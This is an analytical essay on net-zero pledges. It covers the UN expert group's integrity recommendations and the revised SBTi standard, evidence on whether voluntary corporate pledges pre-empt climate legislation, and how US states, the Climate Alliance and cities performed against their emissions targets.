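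The group therefore recommended that governments regulate pledges, transition plans and disclosure, starting with large corporate emitters, including private and state-owned ones. Voluntary bodies would still have a role. Campaigns would recruit leaders and test demanding practices, the best of these would become common rules through international standards, and legislators could then copy rules based on tested practices. Jurisdictions that produced nearly half of world GDP already required at least some sustainability reporting, so the group was asking governments to extend something they had begun.

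The argument has a gap, because a law that requires a company to publish a verified plan makes false claims riskier but doesn't require the company to emit less. A company could comply by accurately reporting that it has no target. The group knew this and also called for carbon pricing and other measures that act on emissions directly, but its specific proposals mostly concern whether companies' disclosures are honest and complete.

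### What became of the recommendations

The group was an advisory panel and could not enforce its recommendations. Its work ended when it published its report. Its influence then depended on whether organizations that had members, set standards or held legal powers adopted its advice.

Guterres asked voluntary initiatives to bring their rules into line with the recommendations by the next climate conference, COP28, at the latest. The United Nations turned the recommendations into a checklist on which pledgers can record their own compliance. The Global Covenant of Mayors, with a center at the World Resources Institute, produced a version for city networks, *Integrity Matters for Cities, States, and Regions* (2023).

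The experts had wanted a "Task Force on Net Zero Regulation", but the body launched at COP28 in 2023 was called the Taskforce on Net Zero *Policy*. Viñes Fiestas co-chairs it and McKenna is on its board, alongside people from the OECD, UN agencies and the European Central Bank, according to PRI's *Taskforce on Net Zero Policy*. PRI, the Principles for Responsible Investment, is an investor network that provides the taskforce's secretariat. The taskforce shares research among regulators and gives technical support, but it does not write rules.

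The group's supporters can cite the taskforce's survey, PRI's *Policy Matters* (2025), which found that the number of policies in G20 countries steering companies and financial institutions toward net zero had tripled since 2020. A count the year before had found more than 1,000. The growth began two years before the expert group existed, so the group can claim at most part of the credit. The taskforce also described a reversal of US federal policy, the possible dilution of flagship EU measures, and sometimes successful lobbying by oil and gas, automotive and heavy industry. Viñes Fiestas wrote that many policies were still "high-level or advisory" and that accountability was weak, particularly over corporate lobbying.

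The UN climate convention's secretariat, the UNFCCC, took up the lack of an international verification system. In June 2023 it published a draft plan for a "Recognition and Accountability Framework". Its head, Simon Stiell, then asked Sarah Bloom Raskin and Bing Leng to consult widely on how to put the transparency recommendation into practice. In May 2024 they suggested upgrading the UN's public portal for climate action, the think tank C2ES reported. The secretariat announced a pilot at COP30 in 2025, and full implementation began on November 12, 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Net-zero Recognition Framework*.

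The scheme's name no longer includes "accountability". The secretariat presents it as a "voluntary recognition platform" where participants can show their progress toward net zero. This could make honest pledges easier to find and compare, as the group wanted. But it does not solve the enforcement problem, because a company with something to hide can stay off the platform.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may come closer to giving auditors a standard they can check pledges against. On June 17, 2026, it opened a 12-week consultation on ISO 14060, a draft standard for net-zero organizations that will replace guidelines from 2022. ISO (2026) called it the first international net-zero standard that outsiders can verify. Voting on the draft had closed by September 10, according to *Net zero aligned organizations*, an entry by the Serbian standards body, ISS. An ISO standard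 is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, but legislators and large buyers can refer to one much more easily than to a UN panel's recommendations.

### How strict a voluntary standard can be

A voluntary body that adopts the group's criteria risks losing members, because they lose little by leaving. Large banks later left the net-zero finance alliances. A critic of strict criteria could argue that a company with a mediocre target and an annual report is better than one with neither. The group would reply that a label anyone can get is no use to investors, and that regulation removes the dilemma because companies cannot opt out of a law. This reply is sound where such a law exists, but elsewhere the people who run the standard still have to choose between stricter criteria and more members.

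The criteria have also become harder to meet over time. A company that makes its first pledge at the end of 2026 would have about four years to halve its emissions from 2020 levels. By late 2025 Viñes Fiestas herself was writing that the world would inevitably overshoot 1.5°C, although the group had built its criteria on pathways with little or no overshoot.

SBTi, the main body that validates company targets, had to make this choice when it revised its Corporate Net-Zero Standard. It released version 2.0 on June 11, 2026, after two years of work. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) gives the effective date as January 31, 2027, and companies may keep using the old version for a year after that. The new version divides companies into Category A, typically larger and in higher-income countries, and Category B, typically smaller and in lower-income ones. The table draws on SBTi's documents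 and on Hans and Mooldijk's (2026) review, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*.

| | Expert group, 2022 | SBTi, previous version | SBTi, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Required | Required | Optional |
| Near-term targets | Every five years | 5–10 years | Five years |
| Scope 3 target | Required | Near-term target required if scope 3 is over 40% of emissions | Required for Category A, optional for B |
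| Offsets toward targets | Barred for interim targets | Barred | Barred |
| Transition plan | Required, public | Not required | Required; publication optional for B |
| Emissions left at net zero | As close to zero as possible | At most 5–10% in most sectors | No maximum set |

SBTi moved closer to the group's position on planning and checking. A company's highest governing body must now approve its targets, and Category A companies need outside assurance of their emissions data. Companies that sell fossil fuel products must commit to phasing out revenue from unabated fuels, whose emissions are not captured. At the end of each five-year cycle, a company is assessed on what it achieved, whereas SBTi used to look only at the target.

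SBTi moved away from the expert group's position on the end goal, and a company can now hold a validated target without promising to reach net zero. Hans and Mooldijk of NewClimate Institute accepted that the standard covers the main elements of a credible target, but criticized how much choice it gives companies over methods. Two competitors could set targets that outsiders cannot compare. They thought SBTi might become mainly a campaign to get many companies to act, and no longer a way to identify the leaders.

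SBTi argues that companies need flexibility because they differ in how much influence they have over their suppliers and customers. Watson (2026) explained in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* that companies now pursue targets on a "best-efforts basis", using every available means and dealing with obstacles as they arise. This resembles the duty of genuine effort that Mayer and the International Court of Justice found in the Paris Agreement. The approach is fairer than a strict pass or fail for a company that depends on a power grid it doesn't control, but it makes failure harder to establish because someone has to judge whether the company really tried.

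Others could object that the expert group was too lenient, and that its conditions for a good pledge lent respectability to promises it should have rejected. It required every pledge to represent a "fair share" of the global effort but, as Higham pointed out, did not fully explain how to work one out, so each pledger can choose a convenient answer. ISO (2026) lists an approach to fair share among the main elements of its draft standard. The group also named SBTi and the Transition Pathway Initiative, among others, as bodies that could verify targets. Higham, whose institute hosts the Initiative's research center, noted that the Initiative does not fully verify companies' emissions or plans.

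Shein's case shows the problem with relying on validators. The ultra-fast-fashion company obtained SBTi's 1.5°C validation for its 2030 and 2050 targets under the previous standard. That put it in the same category as H&M, though Hans and Mooldijk saw substantial differences in the integrity of the two companies' strategies. A validated target was never enough for the group's "net zero aligned" label, which also requires verified progress. But nobody has the authority to award or withdraw that label. SBTi will start validating targets under version 2.0 of its standard in early 2027, and those targets run for five years, so its first end-of-cycle assessments of progress against them are due around 2032.

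## The case that pledges delay binding law, and the evidence on it

A legislature that considers a climate law before SBTi's first assessments of progress will have seen companies' promises but few of their results. Some economists and political scientists think this timing suits companies, because a promise can persuade people that a law is unnecessary long before anyone can check whether the company kept it.

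In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a Cato Institute essay, the economist Thomas Lyon wrote that a sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection seems "strange, if not downright suspicious". He gave an innocent explanation: pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, so companies save money by polluting less. The less innocent explanation is that companies offer a small improvement to avoid having to make a large one. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, described this strategy in an article for the university's business school (2019). He argued that firms do more than the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves. Outside environmental policy, he suggested that stock exchanges may adopt circuit breakers to head off a tax.

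A pledge can delay climate laws by influencing the people who would otherwise press legislators to act, even if the company making it is sincere. This differs from lobbying against those laws, which tries to change the legislators' own minds, although a company can do both.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, explains why the pledges are likely to be broad but shallow. Companies that want to reduce political pressure as cheaply as possible do best when the whole industry joins and each member promises little, which protects them all. A company that promised much more would make the others look bad, so the arrangement depends on every member keeping its promises small.

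### How a voluntary cut can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) turned the idea into an economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In the model, people who want a law campaign for it only if they expect to gain more than the campaign costs them. Companies prevent the campaign by making these people better off. They cut pollution until the further improvement a law would bring is no longer worth campaigning for.

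Here is an example with invented numbers. A proposed law would cut an industry's emissions by 30 million tonnes a year. Each tonne cut is worth $50 to the public, so the law is worth $1.5 billion. Cuts become more expensive as the industry makes more of them. The first 10 million tonnes cost $100 million, the first 18 million cost $324 million, and all 30 million cost $900 million. A campaign for the law costs $300 million and has an even chance of success.

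Without a pledge, the campaign is worthwhile because the public can expect half of $1.5 billion, minus the $300 million, which leaves $450 million. The industry can expect to pay half of $900 million, or $450 million.

If the industry first cuts 18 million tonnes voluntarily, the law would add only 12 million tonnes, worth $600 million. An even chance of gaining that is worth $300 million, exactly what the campaign costs, so the campaigners have nothing to gain by going ahead. The industry pays $324 million, and the public gets cuts worth $900 million without paying for a campaign.

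| What happens | Expected cut (million tonnes) | Public's gain after campaign costs | Industry's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, and a campaign for the law | 15 | $450 million | $450 million |
| Industry promises 18 and delivers 18 | 18 | $900 million | $324 million |
| Industry promises 18 and delivers 9 | 9 | $450 million | $81 million |
| Industry promises 5, and campaigners still give up | 5 | $250 million | $25 million |

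In the second row everyone gains, because the law was uncertain and the campaign was expensive. If the campaign had an 80 percent chance of success, the industry would have to offer cuts of 22.5 million tonnes to stop it. The public would still gain, but only because it saved the cost of campaigning, since emissions would fall by less than the 24 million tonnes expected from the campaign.

In this example, the public cannot lose as long as people judge the offer correctly and the industry keeps its word, because they can always refuse the offer and campaign instead. The public loses when people overrate the pledge. In the third row, the industry delivers only half of what it promised. The public is no worse off financially than if it had campaigned, but emissions fall by 9 million tonnes instead of an expected 15 million. If the industry delivered any less, the public would lose money too.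 In the last row, campaigners give up in return for a promise they should have refused.

The industry's offer also depends on the threat of a law. If the law's chance of passing falls below 20 percent, a $300 million campaign isn't worth running even when companies have promised nothing, so companies have no political reason to cut anything. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this part of the model in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation, measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups, increased. This is good evidence that firms respond to a threat, but it does not establish that their response prevented a law.

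The model therefore fits the American pledges of June 2017 rather badly. Hundreds of companies signed even though a federal climate law was a remote prospect that summer. Some may have been thinking about state legislatures or the next president. They may also have been responding to customers. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, companies facing no active regulator restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain at the companies' expense. In the same model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays, a less comfortable result for supporters of pledges.

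### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Pre-emption works only if voluntary action leads the people who might demand a law to demand less. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation group Audubon) and government officials reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

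The result for officials is the most worrying, because an official can drop a proposal before voters hear of it. However, net-zero pledges are limited in how much they can delay binding law, because full participation matters and about 64 percent of the large companies in the Net Zero Tracker's database have a net-zero or similar target. An industry with conspicuous holdouts should be less protected from binding law by its members' promises than one whose companies have all signed up together.

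Before Switzerland voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, political scientists at ETH Zurich studied whether voluntary measures by companies would reduce support for it. The initiative would have required companies based in Switzerland to meet human rights and environmental standards abroad, and made them liable in Swiss courts for damage they caused there. Thomas Bernauer's team interviewed more than 3,000 citizens in November 2018. *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019) reports that 60 percent said they would vote for the initiative and 18 percent against. In a hypothetical scenario where companies took strong voluntary measures, the predicted yes vote was lower, at 50 to 55 percent.

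Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer analyzed a nationally representative experiment with 1,564 respondents in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). They also found baseline support for regulation of about 60 percent. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but the drop was substantial only when the initiatives were credible. This qualifies the American result. A modest program can be credible if companies visibly carry it out, while a vague promise for 2050 may not persuade anyone to give up on a law.

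A fall of 5 to 10 percentage points in support matters more in a close vote like this one than it would for a very popular proposal. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of voters supported the initiative, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. Parliament's counter-proposal became law instead, imposing reporting and due-diligence duties but no new liability. We can't tell from the survey whether voluntary measures made the difference, since voters had also heard two years of campaigning and knew that a milder law was on offer. But the outcome shows that a demand for strict regulation can lead to a weaker law rather than no law.

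### When people feel they have already done enough

One explanation for these results is that people see progress and conclude that the problem needs less attention. Seth Werfel, then a Stanford graduate student, studied this in Japan, where the government had encouraged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) describes his survey of about 12,000 people. He asked all of them about raising a tax on carbon emissions, but he also gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions and asked which ones they had taken. Those who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax.

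Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Compared with their earlier answers, support for government action fell the most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect. But respondents who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, even though agreeing with a statement saves no energy. This effect was largest among respondents who said they cared most about the environment.

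Werfel's published paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), attributes the effect to people's belief that enough progress had been made. He also tested whether people opposed the tax because the checklist made them feel morally good, but that survey was inconclusive. The respondents were thinking about their own use of lights and air conditioners, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about corporate pledges.

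Later work on personal behavior has produced mixed results. In *Crowding out*, a Landcare Research survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, some respondents first read about the importance of individual action on climate change, which reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture. *Moderating spillover* presents evidence that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when respondents read that individuals, not industry, would bear the policy's costs. Werfel had asked about a carbon tax, which many people expect to pay themselves.

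The most realistic test so far, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), found no crowding out. Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues ran the experiment in Switzerland shortly before a referendum on a climate law. They offered some of their 2,051 participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund and gave a control group only standard financial information. Participants then read arguments from both campaigns and could donate part of their payout to either one, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy*. The offer did not reduce donations to the campaign for the law or people's intention to vote for it. If anything, it slightly increased support, and a replication in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

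A donation is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer because the donor gives up money. But the offer of a green fund may simply remind people that they care about the climate, without telling them that an industry is fixing its emissions. Malhotra's team and the Swiss researchers tested what happens when people learn that companies are acting on the problem a law would address, which is much closer to a net-zero pledge. On that narrower question, the evidence supports the critics, at least when the voluntary action looks serious.

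### Exposing a weak pledge may not revive demand for a law

A supporter of pledges could reply that if companies promise too little, journalists and campaigners will say so, and voters will want binding law again. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 on a representative sample of 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age.

Each respondent read about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of Swiss households' plastic waste, by the end of 2020. A third group read the same description and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article about retailers argued that disposable paper products are no better for the environment than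 plastic ones, and that retailers would have to sell fewer convenience products to make a real difference.

People who read the accusation rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. They were also more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. But they were not significantly more supportive of reporting requirements or stricter regulation than the neutral group. Their support for mandatory reporting was 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read only the companies' claims, and this difference was only marginally significant.

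The average combines groups that responded differently. Respondents on the political left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary measures, and the accusation did not raise their support above the neutral group's. Respondents on the right tended to become more supportive of regulation. Kolcava suggests that support for regulating disposable products may already have been near its ceiling. In the retail version, the accusation also made people more likely to hold consumers responsible for the problem, which may have made some of them less likely to ask the government to act.

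He concludes that short-run changes in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest about their promises, and that organized petitions and campaigns matter more. This makes the third row of the table more troubling, because when an industry delivers half of what it promised, someone still has to fund a new campaign, and public anger will not necessarily produce one.

### From an opinion to a law

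The main advantage of these experiments is that they randomly assign some people to read about a pledge and others not to, so they can test whether pledges weaken demand for laws. This is hard to tell from a country that has many corporate pledges and few climate laws. The pledges might have weakened the demand for laws, or companies might have pledged because voters wanted action and the government would not provide it.

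But the experiments measure only the first part of the process. Most record what people say a few minutes after reading a short text, not what they think after months of news coverage in which opponents point out the pledge's weaknesses and supporters defend it. Even a lasting change in opinion must influence politicians before it can change the law. Kolcava cites research showing that citizens' preferences influence what governments do, but his experiment does not test that step. Malhotra's results for officials come closer to testing it, because officials help make rules, but they still measure survey answers rather than votes on bills.

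Researchers would also struggle to find pre-emption in the historical record even if it were common. Parliamentary archives don't record laws that nobody proposed, and companies rarely announce that they made a pledge to prevent a law. The experiments make it plausible that pledges weaken the pressure for legislation, but they can't show how many laws have failed for that reason.

### The stepping-stone reply

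People who see pledges as a stepping stone expect companies that have already cut their emissions to oppose a law less, because complying would cost them less. For the invented industry, the law would cost $900 million before its pledge, but only another $576 million once it has cut 18 million tonnes. The UN expert group's "ambition loop" depends on this sort of change in companies' interests.

But the pledge also changes the public's interests, and in this example it changes them more than the industry's. It cuts the law's value to the public from $1.5 billion to $600 million, because the industry has already made the cheap cuts. The remaining tonnes cost an average of $48 each to cut, barely less than the $50 that cutting them is worth. The pledge therefore weakens campaigners' reasons to demand the law as well as companies' reasons to resist it. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly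 costs rise and whether the law would go well beyond what companies have already done.

A voluntary program can also give lawmakers something to copy. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule that borrowed from a voluntary reporting framework, the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. Companies already knew how to produce much of the information, and officials did not have to invent the categories.

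The growth in G20 net-zero policies since 2020, described in the previous section, also fits the stepping-stone view, because corporate targets multiplied over the same years. But rising public concern about climate change could have produced both trends, so they don't establish on their own that the pledges led to the policies.

The SEC's rule also shows that a step toward binding law can easily be reversed. The commission dropped scope 3 emissions from the final version. It suspended the rule within weeks of adopting it, while courts considered challenges, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it voted to stop defending the rule. An effort to rescind it followed. Most companies in the S&P 500 disclose their scope 3 emissions, which the rule would never have required, but their example did not protect this much more limited obligation from a change of government.

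Opponents of regulation can argue that if most large companies already publish the figures voluntarily, a rule would add paperwork but little information. Supporters can answer that a rule would cover the companies that publish nothing and make the rest use comparable methods. Both sides can cite the same voluntary reports, so the reports alone do not predict whether a law will follow.

### What the law can do about a false promise

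A government that is unwilling to require emissions cuts can still ban misleading environmental claims. Pledges then remain voluntary but become partly binding, because a company can be penalized for making a misleading one.

A greenwashing law could make the bargain in the economic model work. The bargain fails when people believe a promise that the industry does not intend to keep. Suppose the industry plans to cut 9 million tonnes but announces 18 million. If the law forces it to announce 9 million, campaigners can see that the offer is too small and continue their campaign.

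The penalty has to be large, however. The industry saves $243 million by delivering only half of what it promised. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $972 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Authorities also have to distinguish a lie from an honest forecast that turned out wrong. A company that misses its target because it could not get the clean electricity it planned to buy may not have misled anyone when it set that target.

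Companies can avoid the risk of being penalized for false claims by saying less. This would help if the pledges they withdrew were worthless, since campaigners could no longer mistake them for progress, but it would do harm if cautious lawyers also persuaded companies with serious plans to stop publishing them, because outsiders would find those plans harder to check. A penalty for false claims therefore works best alongside a duty to report emissions, so that companies cannot escape scrutiny by keeping quiet.

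### When pledges come before a law and when they replace one

Where binding rules followed voluntary action, someone other than the pledging companies had usually pushed for them. In Canada, provinces priced carbon before the national government did. In Switzerland, campaigners collected signatures for a popular initiative after international bodies had spent years issuing voluntary codes of conduct for companies, and parliament responded with its own law. The voluntary measures may have made these laws weaker or easier to write, but they did not take the subject off the political agenda.

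A pledge is most likely to replace a law when a specific proposal could realistically pass, the whole industry acts together, and the pledge is credible enough to impress voters but much cheaper than the proposal. The experiments support the last two conditions, and the model and the data on toxic chemicals support the first. When no law is likely, as in Washington in 2017, a federal pledge has little to pre-empt, and critics who call it a delaying tactic need to identify the law it delayed.

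A pledge's timing and the company's position on legislation are better evidence than the pledge's wording of whether it is meant to replace a law. A company that testifies for a bill that would bind its competitors is helping to bring about a law, while one that opposes the bill and makes its first pledge a month before the vote is offering a substitute.

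## What states and cities delivered

Michael Bloomberg promised on behalf of the "We Are Still In" coalition that the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by the end of 2025. *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the actual cut at about 18 percent. That is 8 percentage points short of the low end of the target, or roughly 520 million tonnes in 2025.

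The national total combines states that passed laws, cities that mostly published plans, and places that did neither.

### How far the country fell short

Rhodium's estimate matters because the official record ends in 2022. In its last published inventory, EPA (2024), the federal Environmental Protection Agency reported net emissions for that year of 5,489 million tonnes, 17 percent below 2005. The agency prepared an inventory for 2023 but did not release it. The Environmental Defense Fund obtained it in May 2025 through a freedom of information request (EDF, *Freedom of Information Act documents for the EPA's greenhouse gas inventory*, 2025).

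The University of Maryland then took over the inventory, using EPA's methods. In *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026) estimate that net emissions in 2024 were 5,299 million tonnes, 0.2 percent higher than the year before. Their uncertainty range is from 5 percent below that estimate to 6 percent above it. Even if emissions in 2025 were 5 percent lower than Rhodium estimates, the cut since 2005 would be 22 percent, still short of the target.

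The 18 percent figure may be slightly too high. Rhodium's later outlook, *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), projects that emissions in 2040 will be 27 to 41 percent below 2005 levels and 12 to 29 percent below 2025 levels. Together, these ranges imply that emissions in 2025 were about 17 percent below 2005 levels.

The table works backward from Gaffney and King's estimate for 2025, using their annual growth rates, so the last column is approximate.

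| Year | Change from the year before | Below the 2005 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 13% |
| 2020 | −11% | 22% |
| 2021 | +6.3% | 18% |
| 2022 | +1.2% | 17% |
| 2023 | −3.5% | 20% |
| 2024 | −0.5% | 20% |
| 2025 | +2.4% | 18% |

The country came closest to its target in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Emissions fell more slowly after the coalition formed than before. They dropped 12 percent in the eleven years to 2016, and only about 6 more percentage points in the next nine. The earlier period included a deep recession, so the slowdown doesn't show that the pledges did harm, but there is little evidence here that they sped up the decline.

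The result is very close to the 17 to 19 percent that America's Pledge projected from measures already in place. Some of that accuracy was luck, since its modelers could not have foreseen the pandemic or the federal climate laws that followed. The further cuts the initiative hoped for from new strategies and new members do not show up in the national total.

### Why emissions fell at all

Most of the reduction came from power plants. C2ES's *U.S. Emissions* reports that power-sector emissions fell 41 percent between 2005 and 2024, and attributes the fall to a shift from coal to natural gas, more renewable electricity, and flat demand. Desai and colleagues describe the switch to gas as a main driver and renewables as a smaller but growing one. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 54 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2024, while gas's share rose from 11 to 42 percent. Gas typically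 has 55 percent less carbon per unit of energy than coal, so a utility that switches because gas is cheaper cuts its emissions by about half without any climate policy.

The rise in emissions in 2025 shows how much this depends on prices. The benchmark price of gas rose 58 percent from a very low 2024 average, so utilities generated 13 percent more electricity from coal than the year before. The power sector's emissions rose 3.8 percent even though solar generation grew by 34 percent. A cold winter also increased emissions from heating buildings by 6.8 percent. These causes were temporary, and Gaffney and King found that the new administration's policies had not yet had a meaningful effect. Even without the 2025 increase, the country's emissions would have been only about 20 percent below their 2005 level.

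The pandemic's effect on emissions had mostly disappeared by then. Emissions fell about 11 percent in 2020 and regained more than half of that the following year. Some of the remaining difference from 2019 may reflect lasting changes such as working from home, but traffic and air travel were at or near record levels in 2025.

The effect of federal law is harder to assess. Congress passed an infrastructure law in 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, which subsidized clean power and electric cars, but wind farms and factories take years to build, so the laws came late for a 2025 deadline. Their effect is clearer in projections for later years. In 2024, Rhodium expected emissions in 2035 to be 38 to 56 percent below 2005 levels. A year later it expected 26 to 35 percent, largely because Congress had cut back the tax credits and the Trump administration was repealing climate regulations.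 Sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids also dropped sharply in the last quarter of 2025, after their tax credits expired.

The country should now reach its 2025 target about five years late. Kolus and colleagues project a cut of 26 to 29 percent by 2030 under current policy. Much of that cut depends on developers rushing to finish solar, wind and battery projects while they can still claim federal credits, which states and cities did not create.

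State policy helped reduce emissions. Gaffney and King credit state and federal regulations, along with cleaner production practices, for a steady fall in methane leaks. Between 2015 and 2025, methane emissions per unit of output fell by 44 percent for gas and 62 percent for oil. State standards also required utilities to buy renewable power, but many of the wind farms that supplied it also earned federal tax credits, and some would have been the cheapest option anyway. Emissions inventories measure how much less a power plant emits, but not how much of the drop is due to state law, federal policy or the price of turbines.

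The period is a poor test of what states, cities and companies could do on their own, because the federal government was hostile to climate policy for most of the first four years, supportive for the next four, and hostile again in 2025. The country had federal support for about half the time and still missed its target by a wide margin. That is strong evidence against Bloomberg's claim that it could meet the target without federal help, though it doesn't show that the states achieved nothing.

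### The Alliance states and the others

The best evidence for the states comes from the U.S. Climate Alliance, a coalition of governors. Its members together cut net emissions 24 percent below 2005 levels by 2023, compared with 16 percent for the other states and 19 percent for the country as a whole (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2025). Rhodium calculated these figures from federal data, so they don't depend on the governors' own accounts.

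An eight-point lead is substantial, but 12 of the 18 years it covers came before the Alliance existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by 2017 emissions were already 15 percent below 2005 levels in the member states and 9 percent below in the others. Six of the eight points would then predate the Alliance, which could have caused at most the other two. A researcher could separate the periods by comparing how fast each group cut emissions before and after 2017, preferably among states with similar power plants.

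The members also differ from other states in ways that joining did not cause. They have about 55 percent of the population and 60 percent of the economy but produce only about 40 percent of the emissions. Emissions per person are therefore about 1.8 times as high in non-member states. States with many refineries, coal plants and gas fields have more to lose from climate policy, and their governors are less likely to join. Governors who do join were probably elected by voters who already wanted climate laws.

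Coal also declined outside the member states. The Alliance cut its power-sector emissions by 45 percent between 2005 and 2023, but the national reduction was 41 percent by 2024, so other states can't have been far behind. The Alliance's total emissions fell by 3.5 percent in 2023, and Gaffney and King give the same figure for the whole country. When the Alliance's emissions rose slightly in 2022, U.S. Climate Alliance (2024) called the increase "consistent with national trends".

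The estimates have also changed. The Alliance first reported a 19 percent cut in emissions by 2022, then revised it to 21 percent after EPA and Rhodium updated their data and methods. That two-point revision equals a quarter of the Alliance states' lead over other states.

The Alliance's own goal was to cut its members' emissions by at least 26 percent by 2025. In March 2026, U.S. Climate Alliance (2026) still described the coalition as on track, citing 2023 data. That looks optimistic. To get from 24 percent in 2023 to 26 percent in 2025, members had to cut emissions by about another 2.6 percent, while national emissions rose by about 2 percent. If members followed the national trend, they ended 2025 at just under 23 percent. They may have done better, since some of the growth in electricity demand was in Texas, which isn't a member. But to reach the goal, they would have needed to beat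 the national trend by more than four points in two years, after beating it by only five in the previous eighteen.

A defender of the Alliance could fairly argue that founding dates matter little, because California and New York were passing climate laws long before 2017 and those laws may explain much of the lead. If so, the lead is evidence of what state legislatures can do, but much weaker evidence for the value of a governor's signature on a joint statement.

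### State programs that bind companies

California's carbon market limits the total emissions of power plants, refineries, large factories and fuel suppliers, and lowers the limit over time. The state issues permits up to that limit, and each company must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative does the same for power plants in the north-eastern states. Clean-electricity statutes work like renewable portfolio standards, but require a rising share of carbon-free power.

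None of this is voluntary for the companies. If a power plant emits 3 million tonnes a year and permits cost $20 a tonne, its owner has to spend $60 million on permits or reduce the plant's emissions, whether or not it ever signed a pledge. An owner that hands in too few permits has broken the law, and the state can penalize it.

The rule binds power companies, but nobody can make a state keep its program. New Jersey left the north-eastern market at the end of 2011 and returned in 2020. The rule therefore lasts only as long as the state's politicians support it, which is also true of most national laws.

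The emissions cap results that the coalition's supporters cite are evidence that climate law works at the state level. They give no reason to expect similar results from a company's promise about its own conduct, or from the Alliance's joint goals, which nobody can enforce.

State programs have limits. A cap in one state can move pollution to another, for example when a utility closes a plant at home and imports electricity from a coal plant across the border. States also operate under federal law and alongside federal agencies. In 2025, the Department of Energy ordered a few coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, and Gaffney and King list those orders among the reasons coal retirements slowed. Only 2.5 gigawatts of coal capacity had closed by November, compared with an average of nearly 9 gigawatts a year since 2020.

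### What cities promised and measured

Most city climate plans have no comparable legal force. *Pledges and Progress* (Markolf, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020), the fullest American study, examined the country's 100 most populous cities as of 2017. It drew on reports and websites from the cities themselves and from networks such as the Global Covenant of Mayors, as Clark explained for the University of California.

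Only 45 of the 100 cities had both an emissions target and a baseline inventory to measure it against. Another 22 had promised to cut emissions but lacked a specific target or a completed baseline, leaving 33 with no such commitment. The 45 cities had about 40 million residents, 12 percent of the US population. They typically aimed to cut emissions 80 percent by 2050, and 17 of them had adopted or updated their plans since President Trump took office in January 2017.

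Of the 45 cities, 32 had published an emissions inventory after their baseline, and emissions had fallen in 26 of them and risen in six. Of the 13 that had not, six had set their baselines so recently that a later inventory was not yet due. Los Angeles had cut its emissions by about 47 percent since 1990, while emissions in Tucson, which had been expanding into the desert, had risen by 39 percent.

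Roughly two-thirds of the cities had fallen behind their plans, which can happen even when a city reduces its emissions. Greensboro, North Carolina, did best, with emissions 20 percent below its target level. Chicago's emissions were 50 percent above its target level. On average, the cities still had to cut their annual emissions by 64 percent by 2050.

These results are often only indirectly relevant to the 2017 pledges because the data are too old. Only two of the 45 cities had an inventory for 2017, and none had one for 2018 or 2019. Markolf and colleagues measured how cities had carried out earlier promises, some of them made decades ago. Their findings help predict how mayors' pledges tend to turn out, but they don't show what any mayor did after signing the letter.

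The cities also compiled their own inventories, using different baseline years and methods, so small differences between cities mean little. The inventories don't show how much a plan changed emissions, either. A city's emissions normally include those from the electricity it uses, so they will fall if the state forces the regional utility to close a coal plant, even if the mayor does nothing. In estimating future savings, Markolf and colleagues assumed that emissions would stay flat without the plans, and they named better ways of estimating what would happen without them as a research priority.

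The authors thought the lack of legal force was part of the problem. Most targets outside California were not binding, which left most communities with "no real incentive" to meet difficult ones. Small budgets also mattered, as did city boundaries, because a mayor has little control over suburban commuters or power plants outside the city.

Even if all 45 cities reached their final targets, most of which are decades away, they would cut emissions by about 365 million tonnes a year. That is 6 percent of US emissions in 2017, and less than the country's shortfall in 2025.

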